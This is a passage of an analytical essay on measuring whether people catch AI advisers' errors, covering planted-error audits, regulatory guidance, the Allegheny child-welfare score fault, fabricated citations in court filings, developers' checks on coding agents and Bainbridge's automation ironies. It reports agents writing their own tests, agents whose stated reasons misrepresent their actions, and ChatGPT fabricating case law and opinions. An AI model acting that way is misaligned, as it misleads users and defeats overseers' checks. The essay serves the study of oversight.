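So far the audit has measured how many planted errors the pharmacists catch. The hospital probably cares more about the natural errors they miss, which nobody has noticed. In 1972 Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed a way to estimate how many bugs testers had missed in a computer program. He suggested planting known bugs, seeing what share of them the testers found, and assuming they had found the same share of the program's own bugs. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by releasing tagged fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

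Suppose the tester plants S errors and the pharmacists catch s of them. They also catch n natural errors out of an unknown total, N. If every error has the same chance of being caught, the two shares should be about equal:

s/S ≈ n/N, and therefore N ≈ n·S/s.

If the pharmacists catch 30 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 75%. If they also catch 60 natural errors, then there were about 80 natural errors (60 ÷ 0.75), and the pharmacists missed about 20.

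With only 40 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 60% to 86%. That uncertainty alone would put the number of natural errors between 70 and 100, and the number missed between 10 and 40. The estimate also assumes that all 60 catches were real errors. If the panel finds that 10 were rejections of correct doses, n falls to 50, and the estimate falls to about 67 natural errors, 17 of them missed.

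The method depends heavily on planted and natural errors being equally hard to catch. If the pharmacists caught only half of the natural errors, their 60 catches would mean that there were 120 such errors and they missed 60, three times as many as first estimated. Planted errors are probably easier to catch in many settings, especially when the adviser knows more than the person, so Mills's figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

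Splitting the errors by type helps a little. Suppose that 20 of the planted errors were wrong numbers, of which the pharmacists caught 18, and the other 20 were omissions, of which they caught 12. The overall catch rate is still 75%. But if 18 of the natural catches were wrong numbers and 42 were omissions, the separate estimates are:

wrong numbers: 18 ÷ 0.90 = 20

omissions: 42 ÷ 0.60 = 70.

This gives 90 natural errors in total, with 30 missed instead of 20. The original estimate was too low because omissions made up half of the planted errors but most of the natural ones. The hospital still has to assume that, within each type, the errors it planted are as hard to spot as the system's own.

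It could test that assumption by having the panel recheck a random sample of the doses that pharmacists accepted. But misses are rare. If 20 of 4,000 accepted doses are wrong, a sample of 400 would contain about two of them, too few to tell whether the true number is 20 or 60. The recheck would also miss natural errors that neither the pharmacists nor the panel can recognise.

### How long an audit takes

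A useful score for one person needs many planted errors. For airport screeners, a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took about 100. The number of working days is

days = planted errors needed ÷ (recommendations per day × share planted).

Someone who reviews 20 recommendations a day, with errors in 2.9% of them, would need 100 ÷ (20 × 0.029), or about 172 working days, to see 100 errors. That is more than eight months. The hospital can go faster by planting more errors, but the more it plants, the less the audit resembles ordinary work. The last column assumes that the system gets 2% of doses wrong by itself.

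| Share of advice with planted errors | Working days to reach 100 | Share of all advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 172 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 50 | 11.8% |
| 20% | 25 | 21.6% |

If the audit planted errors in 20% of dose recommendations, a pharmacist would see about four wrong doses a day and would soon stop treating the system's advice as she normally does.

If the hospital only wants to know how its pharmacists perform as a group, it can pool their results. At the lowest rate in the table, twenty pharmacists would together see 100 planted errors in about nine working days. But a pharmacist who approves everything could go unnoticed in the average, since each would have seen only about five errors.

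Comparing people with and without advice takes more errors than measuring either alone. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of cases that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

If pharmacists working alone would get 90% of the affected doses right and those who see wrong advice get 75% right, the formula gives about 97 cases per group. If the rates are 80% and 75%, it gives about 1,090. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, but each pharmacist handles several, so a real audit would need somewhat more. A single hospital department can therefore detect a large loss of judgment within weeks, but would struggle to detect a small one.

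The method suits people who make frequent, routine decisions, such as pharmacists, loan officers, benefit clerks and content moderators. It is close to useless for a minister or chief executive who takes ten big decisions a year on an AI system's advice. At a planting rate of 2.9%, she would need about 345 years to meet 100 planted errors. Even if half of the advice contained a planted error, it would take 20 years, and a sensible person would have stopped taking the advice by then. The other steps fail too, because experts rarely agree on the right answer to a large decision, and a false recommendation to close a factory could leak before anyone blocked it. An auditor could give her simulated decisions instead, but a good score on those would not show how much care she takes over real ones.

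### What regulators ask for

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests something close to such an audit. Its guidance page on checking AI decisions, *Human review*, lists "mystery shopping" among the options organisations might consider. In these exercises, "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI".

Read literally, the ICO's description has the tester give a reviewer misleading information after she disagrees with the system, presumably to see whether she backs down. That would show whether she can keep to her judgment under pressure, as in Lavinda's remark about the teaching assistant, but not whether she notices errors, because she has already disagreed. The ICO may have meant that the tester supplies misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees. That would be a planted-error audit,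 and only that version yields a catch rate. The ICO also says the exercise ensures that reviewers' input is meaningful, but a test can only show whether it is.

The same page contains firmer expectations. Organisations should log each time a reviewer overrides the system and why, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and write a test plan that covers the sampling method, the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate. That plan is for testing the AI system's accuracy, but a hospital could use the same headings to test its pharmacists.

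A hospital might want the results for legal reasons. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* says that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count in law as solely automated. As the VioGén figure of 95% showed, the rate of agreement cannot establish whether reviewers assess the outputs, but catches of planted errors are one of the few kinds of evidence that could. The ICO also wants reviewers to feel confident that they can override the system without being penalised, so an employer who punished every false rejection in an audit would undermine the judgment the audit was meant to protect.

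Parliament has since changed the rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the ICO consulted on draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Under the draft, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft puts more emphasis on the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer must be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks", and ad hoc spot checks are not enough. An organisation therefore can't call a process human because somebody looks at a few of its decisions, but this does not rule out testing the reviewers with a few planted errors. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice.

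For recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* allows employers either to keep people meaningfully involved throughout or to let the system decide, with the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions. If an employer chose the first option and its recruiters caught almost none of the planted errors, it would have good reason to doubt that their involvement was meaningful.

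Regulators currently rely mostly on organisations' own reports of whether they check AI outputs. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's costs and benefits, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs. Only 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. Someone can open every relevant reading and still miss the error, so even an honest report of checking is weak evidence of how many mistakes the checks catch.

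Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its outputs. The article does not set a minimum catch rate or require planted errors, so a provider might try to comply with warnings and an override button. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

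The EDPS goes further than the Act or the British guidance, though it presents its 2025 paper as practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. It recommends regular external audits that examine how far people accept a system's outputs uncritically. It also proposes *awareness checkpoints*, short tasks that test people's attention while they work, such as simulated anomalies. Its example is threat image projection at airports, which it credits with keeping screeners alert. In a short audit, however, that extra alertness would inflate the scores.

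Laux, in a proposal the EDPS describes, wants institutions to publish the results of empirical tests of their human oversight. Airports are still the main source of published results from people's everyday work, and most of those screeners had no machine advising them. For AI advice, the published catch rates come mainly from trials whose participants had agreed to take part. A hospital could give others a basis for comparison by publishing just its pooled counts of catches and false rejections, with an unaided baseline.

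## Mistakes that arose on their own in working systems

A software fault can provide the same kind of evidence as a planted error. If a system gives wrong advice for months and someone later works out what it should have displayed, researchers can compare how people responded to the wrong advice with how they responded to the right advice. The people are doing their ordinary jobs, and nobody has to deceive them.

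### A faulty risk score in Allegheny County

Such mistakes arose at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect, known as referrals. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that predicts, for each child in a referral, the risk of removal from the home and the risk of another referral. The tool converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score. If any child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the referral a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

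The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the real values, so the tool had scored some families as if parts of their history were blank. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown on screen. Most were the same or close, but some were far apart. The sample of 11,802 referrals excluded those that the law required the county to investigate, those without a score and those about families already under investigation.

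Among referrals with similar displayed scores, workers investigated a different share when the scores were wrong than when they were right, so they were not simply following the tool.

| Referrals | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Those labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | about 30% |

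Workers therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken labels and somewhat fewer than 34% of the correct ones. The difference is small, with a d′ probably between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on how many labels were wrong. Many of the mistaken labels may have been for families just below the cut-off, for whom investigating was not a bad decision, and rejecting a label meant asking a supervisor. The difference is clearer among the middling scores, where d′ is about 0.8 if we treat an investigation as a rejection of the score. This figure is rough, because a score of 13 is not an instruction to drop the case.

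The workers also had much more information than the score. They had heard or read what the caller reported, and they could open the county's records, which held hundreds of items on the people involved. Those records still showed the correct history when the tool was reading zeros. The workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

This is good evidence of retained judgment because the obvious shortcuts cannot explain it. Workers who distrusted every score would also have investigated more of the accurately scored families. The display could not have revealed the errors, since the tool showed only a number. The difference must have come from what workers learned about the families through the call or the records.

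The workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the values behind each score, so they apparently had not. They could decide a case well and keep trusting the system, like the physicians who refused harmful advice without realising that someone had manipulated it. A worker might also have made up her mind during the call and barely looked at the score.

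But the workers as a group did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it arrived, but chose different ones. Among families whose correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after. The 58% is a baseline for decisions made without the tool, though it comes from a different period.

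For those high-risk families, the share was roughly the same whatever score the screen showed, even one more than 12 points too low. In Skitka's flight simulation, by contrast, students with an aid noticed far fewer unannounced events than students without one. The small effect of the displayed score is slightly puzzling, because the tool's arrival had made a large difference. Perhaps having the tool led workers to read the records more closely in every case. Errors that large were also rare, so chance could have hidden a moderate effect.

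Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they treated overestimated families much like accurately scored ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the opposite pattern among judges in Maryland, who were given sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh and follow ones that were mistakenly lenient, at least for violent offences. A catch rate may therefore depend on whether the error pushes people towards the mistake they fear more.

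The recalculated score is also an imperfect answer key because it is still only a prediction, and a worker who departed from it may have been right about the family. The results of investigations provide a partial check. Among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15 that workers sent for investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. So most of the workers' extra investigations were not wasted. But there are no such results for families that nobody investigated, and the worst misses would be among them.

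### Invented cases in court filings

Court records contain many examples of people who failed to catch an AI system's mistakes. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023.

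Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 149 entries in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By late November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

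A court ruling can be strong evidence about an individual, because the judge can ask what that person did. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he testified that he had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself, so he had delegated the checking as well as the research. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she awarded the lawyer who had reported him almost $39,000 in fees and costs.

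People who know that AI makes mistakes don't always check for them. Goble's *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* describes a senior lawyer whom a Delaware judge fined $2,500 in November 2026 for a brief with invented quotations. The lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had an AI policy, had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check AI output.

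### The missing denominator

The count of more than 2,000 such cases includes only mistakes that lawyers missed. When a lawyer finds an invented case in her draft, she deletes it, and the court doesn't learn of it. Without a count of those catches, we can't calculate a catch rate or conclude that lawyers have stopped checking what AI gives them.

One of the few catches to become public did so because the wrong draft was filed. In *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes*, a Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found the invented authorities in an AI-generated draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft reached the court. Hopkins uses the case in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* to argue that organisations should tie an approval to a specific version of a document. If the lawyer's account is true, he caught the error but still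 filed it, and a count of bad filings would record only a miss.

A count of court rulings also leaves out some failures to catch mistakes. In *Dec v. Mullin*, which a US appeals court decided in March 2026, a lawyer had copied two nonexistent cases from another brief. Opposing counsel failed to notice them, and the judges criticised that failure as well, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026). If the court had also missed the fake cases, there would be no ruling about them to count.

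Let D be the number of AI-assisted drafts that contain an invented authority, c the share that the filer catches, and r the share of the remaining ones that a court notices and writes about. Then

entries in the database = D × (1 − c) × r.

Suppose courts write about half of the bad filings they receive, so that r is 0.5. The 2,334 entries would then represent 4,668 bad filings. If filers catch 90% of the drafts with invented authorities, there were 46,680 such drafts, and if they catch 10%, there were about 5,190. Both rates fit the database equally well, so we can't use it to determine which is closer to the truth.

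Trends are just as ambiguous. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes largely to better AI models. But filers raising their catch rate from 90% to about 92% would have produced the same decline, even with the same number of bad drafts. Courts may also have become less inclined to write about such filings, and some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

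Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Lawyers may be better at catching invented cases, but they may also use AI for far more filings, or use tools that invent fewer cases. We can't tell without knowing D for each group.

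The kinds of error in the database also depend on what courts can detect. The company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors in American cases and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). A judge's clerk can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real opinion to see that a brief misdescribes it. Misdescriptions therefore probably make up a larger share of uncaught errors than of caught ones.

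Fortune (2026) reports that researchers looked for nonexistent references in the biomedical literature and found at least one in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. These fractions cover only the fake references that authors, reviewers and editors missed. Calculating a catch rate would also require the number of manuscripts in which somebody found the fake reference and removed it. Without that number, the rise could mean that authors are using AI more, checking it less, or both.

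If a law firm kept each AI draft with the version it filed, it could work out what share of the AI's mistakes its lawyers caught. For example, if 200 drafts contained 50 invented authorities and 3 remained at filing, the catch rate would be 94%. The firm should also count the real cases its lawyers removed because they mistook them for invented ones. Someone outside the matter should check the citations, because otherwise the firm would count only the errors it already knew about.

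### How developers check software agents

Every day, software developers who use AI agents also encounter errors that nobody planted. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents that write and change code. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

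Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, and concentrated on reviewing the result. How closely they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Varying the scrutiny in this way resembles the selective checking that made sense for Clara.

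When reviewing, developers used four shortcuts:

- **Reading the plan instead of the code.** They often agreed a plan with the agent beforehand and assumed that it had kept to it. This fails when the plan is sound but the agent departs from it.
- **Relying on tests.** If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct. Several pointed out that this is only as good as the tests, which the agent sometimes writes as well.
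- **Skimming.** They looked over the names of functions, the agent's stated reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd.
- **Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer said he usually had to trust the model when it used a code library he did not know. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, because nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save time. But in three of the four adaptations, the developer may be judging the agent's work by something else the agent wrote. The checklist in the experiments with Magentic-UI had the same flaw. A passing test is stronger evidence if a person wrote the test, or at least reviewed it, before seeing the code.

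The developers also worked to prevent errors, and a catch rate does not measure prevention. They told agents which files or libraries to leave alone, and divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 tasks without much preparation, gets 20 wrong results and catches 16. With careful preparation she might get only 5 wrong results and catch 3, because the remaining errors are subtler. Her catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, although the number of errors she misses falls from 4 to 2. An auditor who looked only at her catch rate would conclude that her oversight had got worse.

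The interviews describe habits, but Dhanorkar and colleagues did not count how many errors the developers caught or missed, so it is unclear how many each shortcut lets through. The developers were also experienced, had generous resources, and mostly gave their agents fairly small tasks. People with longer tasks or less experience may find checking harder.

### Conditions that prevent checking

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the way companies build and deploy agents makes effective checking unlikely. Agents keep asking for permission to continue, and after many harmless requests people stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". An agent also produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. The person checking them is usually also trying to get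 her own work done with the agent. Sometimes the record is misleading, because the agent's stated reasons are not what drove its actions.

A developer may miss errors under these conditions mainly because of the workload, like Clara when she had too little time for each dose. An auditor could test this by giving the developer some of the same requests on a quiet day.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, a good catch rate will not last. The Allegheny workers had made screening decisions without a score for years before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether workers who joined later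 would do as well, but could not tell from their data.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI or from older kinds of automation. It also relies on the interviews with developers for several points, and Passi is an author of both papers, so the two should not count as independent findings.

Workplaces can also remove the motive for checking. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who did not validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Such workers may still be able to catch mistakes, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants could when they had a reason to try.

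### What natural errors add to planted ones

The Allegheny workers were making decisions about real children and had no reason to suspect a test. The errors were the system's own, so they weren't too obvious or too strange, as errors planted by a tester might be. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a randomised trial that showed workers wrong scores would have been unethical. Accidental errors may be the only way to see how people treat bad advice when they make real, high-stakes decisions.

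When mistakes arise on their own, researchers can't control which cases they affect. A tester would have chosen referrals at random and altered their scores. This fault mainly affected families with something on record, because a zero is correct for a family with no history. Workers therefore had a good chance of spotting the risk for themselves from those families' records. They might have done much worse if the tool had misjudged families about whom the county knew nothing.

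One fault also produces many errors of the same kind. Even a thousand wrong scores from it would mostly test whether workers can make up for missing history. They would not show that workers would notice a tool that gave too much weight to, for instance, a parent's old criminal record. A tester can plant several kinds of error and vary how hard they are to catch.

The public also sees only some of the field evidence. Courts publish rulings about lawyers who failed to check, but organisations seldom disclose faults in their own systems. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such faults are common and that Allegheny County was unusual in being open about this one. A county whose staff had followed the wrong scores would have had more reason to keep quiet. The court cases and the Allegheny result may therefore not be typical.

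Organisations can at least prepare to learn from their next fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not recreate the wrong scores afterwards, and could make their comparison only because the county had recorded what the tool displayed. A hospital should likewise save each recommendation as the doctor saw it, with her decision and the patient data available at the time. When it finds a fault, it can recalculate the advice and count how often doctors in past cases caught an error, missed one or rejected correct advice. It can then plant errors of the same kind in invented cases of varying difficulty, to see whether its doctors do equally well when the patient's records offer less help. If they do, that would also strengthen the case for Mills's method of estimating missed errors from planted ones, at least for faults of that kind.

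## Why the test fails when the adviser knows more than the person

The Allegheny call workers could correct the faulty risk scores because they had the caller's account and the family's full history, which the tool lacked. It is harder to see how someone could correct an adviser that does the whole task better than she does. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this difficulty for people who supervise automated process plants and aircraft.

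Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable, automates as much as possible, and leaves the operator to watch the machine. Bainbridge doubted that people can do this well. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators stop monitoring a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

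Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in what the operator would need to know. The plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check that the computer is doing the job well. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. To recognise a fault, the operator has to know what the process should be doing. In some processes the right values change from minute to minute, so she needs special training or a special display.
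2. If engineers can specify the decisions completely, the computer makes them faster than she can, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria. She cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. She can only judge more generally whether its decisions look acceptable.
3. If the plant uses the computer because human judgment is not good enough for these decisions, she has no sound basis for judging which of them are acceptable.

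Bainbridge concluded that the operator's task is impossible. Her argument is strongest when the operator has little time and no information beyond what the computer has. She acknowledged that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that two large numbers multiply to give a third, even if they could never have found the two numbers themselves. But medical or legal advice can seldom be checked so simply. When it can't, an adviser who knows more than the person creates several problems for a test based on catching mistakes.

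### The remaining errors become rare

When errors are rare, the prevalence effect can be large. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When a tenth of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, although they knew the proportion.

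The majority vote of seven students seemed to miss even more cancerous cells than a single student did. A majority vote strengthens whichever answer is already more common. If each of three readers has a 49% chance of spotting a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two of them spot it is 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, or 48.5%. A hospital that had three people review each recommendation would do better to look again whenever one of them objected, though it would have to handle more false rejections.

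Rare errors also weaken the motive to check. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a person who chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking. Effort costs her c(e), and she corrects an existing error with probability q(e). If her employer pays her R for each correct result, extra effort raises her pay only when the adviser was wrong, which happens with probability p. She therefore stops where

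p·R·q′(e) = c′(e).

With the simple choices q(e) = e and c(e) = ½e², this gives e = p·R. To get her to catch half the errors, the employer must pay 5 units per correct result when 10% of the advice is wrong, and 50 units when 1% is wrong. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this rise. More complicated rules may slow it, but the payment needed still grows without limit as errors become rarer. A person who catches nothing may therefore be responding sensibly to how her employer pays her.

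People also learn less from an adviser that rarely fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a model in which people gain skill by handling the adviser's failures and lose it when the adviser does the work. The share of cases they must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is

h = γ ÷ (φ·π + γ),

where π is the adviser's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast their skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, h is 83% when the adviser fails in 20% of cases and 98% when it fails in 2%. The simple version assumes that checking correct advice teaches people nothing. If it teaches them something, h is lower, but it still rises as the adviser improves unless checking a correct answer teaches as much as diagnosing a failure. This is only a model, though it supports Bainbridge's suggestion that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator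 training.

When an adviser improves, there are fewer mistakes to catch in a fixed number of decisions, but the number of decisions may grow. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because developers use AI. Improved screening halves its error rate, but the agency still approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

### The remaining errors become harder to see

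As an AI adviser improves, it probably stops making obvious mistakes before subtle ones. In the invented figures below, a doctor catches 80% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and her hospital replaces an older system with a newer one. Both columns cover the same number of recommendations.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 60 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 25 |
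| Errors caught | 56 | 9 |
| Catch rate | 56% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 44 | 21 |

Her catch rate falls by almost half, although she catches each kind of error as well as before and her patients are better off. As with the developer who prepared her agent's tasks carefully, it would be wrong to infer from the lower rate that her judgment has declined.

Bainbridge described how a good control system can hide a fault. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, for instance, the controller opens the valve a little further each hour and the temperature stays normal. The operator sees nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate.

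Good presentation can hide a language model's errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Explanations can have a similar effect. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their accuracy fell significantly when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. In Jabbour's trial, explanations slightly reduced the harm from biased predictions, so the effect seems to depend on the kind of explanation.

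Having a second model check the advice doesn't reliably solve this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models judging AI-written clinical notes were worse at noticing missing facts than false ones. None of the five kinds of remedy it tested made their detection good enough to use. The paper cites an experiment with AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, only a quarter to a third.

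Bainbridge's remedy was to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, and to make its failures obvious. She accepted that this might not be the most efficient method. An organisation that bought a system for its superior performance may not want to give up some of that performance so that its staff can check the system's decisions.

### Testers can plant only errors they understand

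A panel of pharmacists can plant only errors it can recognize, such as a wrong dose, so the test will leave out errors about any drug interaction that none of its members has heard of. Bainbridge made the same point about training operators on simulators: "Unknown faults cannot be simulated". The planted errors will therefore tend to be easier to catch than the adviser's own, and this gap is likely to widen as the adviser's knowledge moves beyond the panel's.

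This undermines Mills's method of estimating missed errors from planted ones. In the earlier example, pharmacists caught 30 of 40 planted errors and 60 natural ones. The standard estimate assumes they caught 75% of the natural errors too. The table shows how many natural errors they would have missed if those 60 were a smaller share of the total.

| Share of natural errors caught | Natural errors in total | Natural errors missed |
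|---|---|---|
| 75% (standard estimate) | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 25% | 240 | 180 |
| 10% | 600 | 540 |

If people catch 75% of planted errors but only 25% of natural ones, there are three times as many natural errors as the standard estimate suggests, and nine times as many missed errors. The number of misses grows faster because, with n natural catches and a natural catch rate of c,

missed errors = n × (1 − c) ÷ c.

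A fall in c raises the top of this fraction and lowers the bottom. The hospital would see the same counts in every row, so it could not tell from the audit which row was true.

At the European airport, screeners found a larger share of planted images than of the real items in covert tests, but it is unclear how large this gap is for AI advice. Yin and colleagues suggest that testers could reuse past mistakes that people have corrected. These are probably more realistic than invented errors, but they exclude the mistakes that nobody has recognised, which the hospital most needs to know about.

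### The answer key becomes doubtful

So far the tester has at least had reliable right answers. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems used to test AI systems, shows how difficult it can be to get them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It thought most of the flags were valid and planned a thorough human review.

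According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Earlier human reviews had suggested that only about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the AI consultancy Digital Applied. Experts had checked the answers but missed most of the mistakes until an AI system helped them look.

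After the answer key was corrected, AI models' scores rose but their ranking stayed much the same. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest problems before the correction and 72.5% after. The two figures come from different reports, so the comparison is rough, but the rise suggests that right answers were often marked wrong under the old key.

An audit of people who use AI advice can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a system gets 20 of 1,000 doses wrong and a panel gets 50 wrong, never for the same patient. They disagree about 70 doses, and the system is right about 50 of them. If the hospital trusts the panel, it will score all 70 of the system's recommendations as errors. A pharmacist who judged every dose perfectly would reject 20 of the 70, so her recorded catch rate would be 29%. A pharmacist who shared all of the panel's mistaken beliefs would score 100%,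 despite rejecting 50 correct doses.

Asking more experts helps only if they do not make the same mistakes. The experts may also consult AI systems, and then the answer key is no longer independent. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

In mathematics, this difficulty can be partly avoided because a computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean. Someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly. For one set of 68 problems, Epoch AI used AI to translate the 18 that others had not already translated, and warned that errors might remain. Most advice about treatment or business strategy can't be checked this way, because nobody sees what would have happened under a different choice.

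### The cost of independence

When an adviser is better than the people it advises, they also lose accuracy by acting on their own judgment. In this example, the adviser is right in 980 of 1,000 cases. The doctor catches 30% of its errors, about the same share as the physicians caught in the drafted messages, and rejects only 5% of its correct recommendations.

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects | Total |
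|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Advice is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

She corrects at most 6 decisions, and that many only if she finds the right answer each time. She also rejects 49 good recommendations. If each case has only one right answer, she ends up with at most 937 correct decisions, compared with 980 if she had approved everything without reading it.

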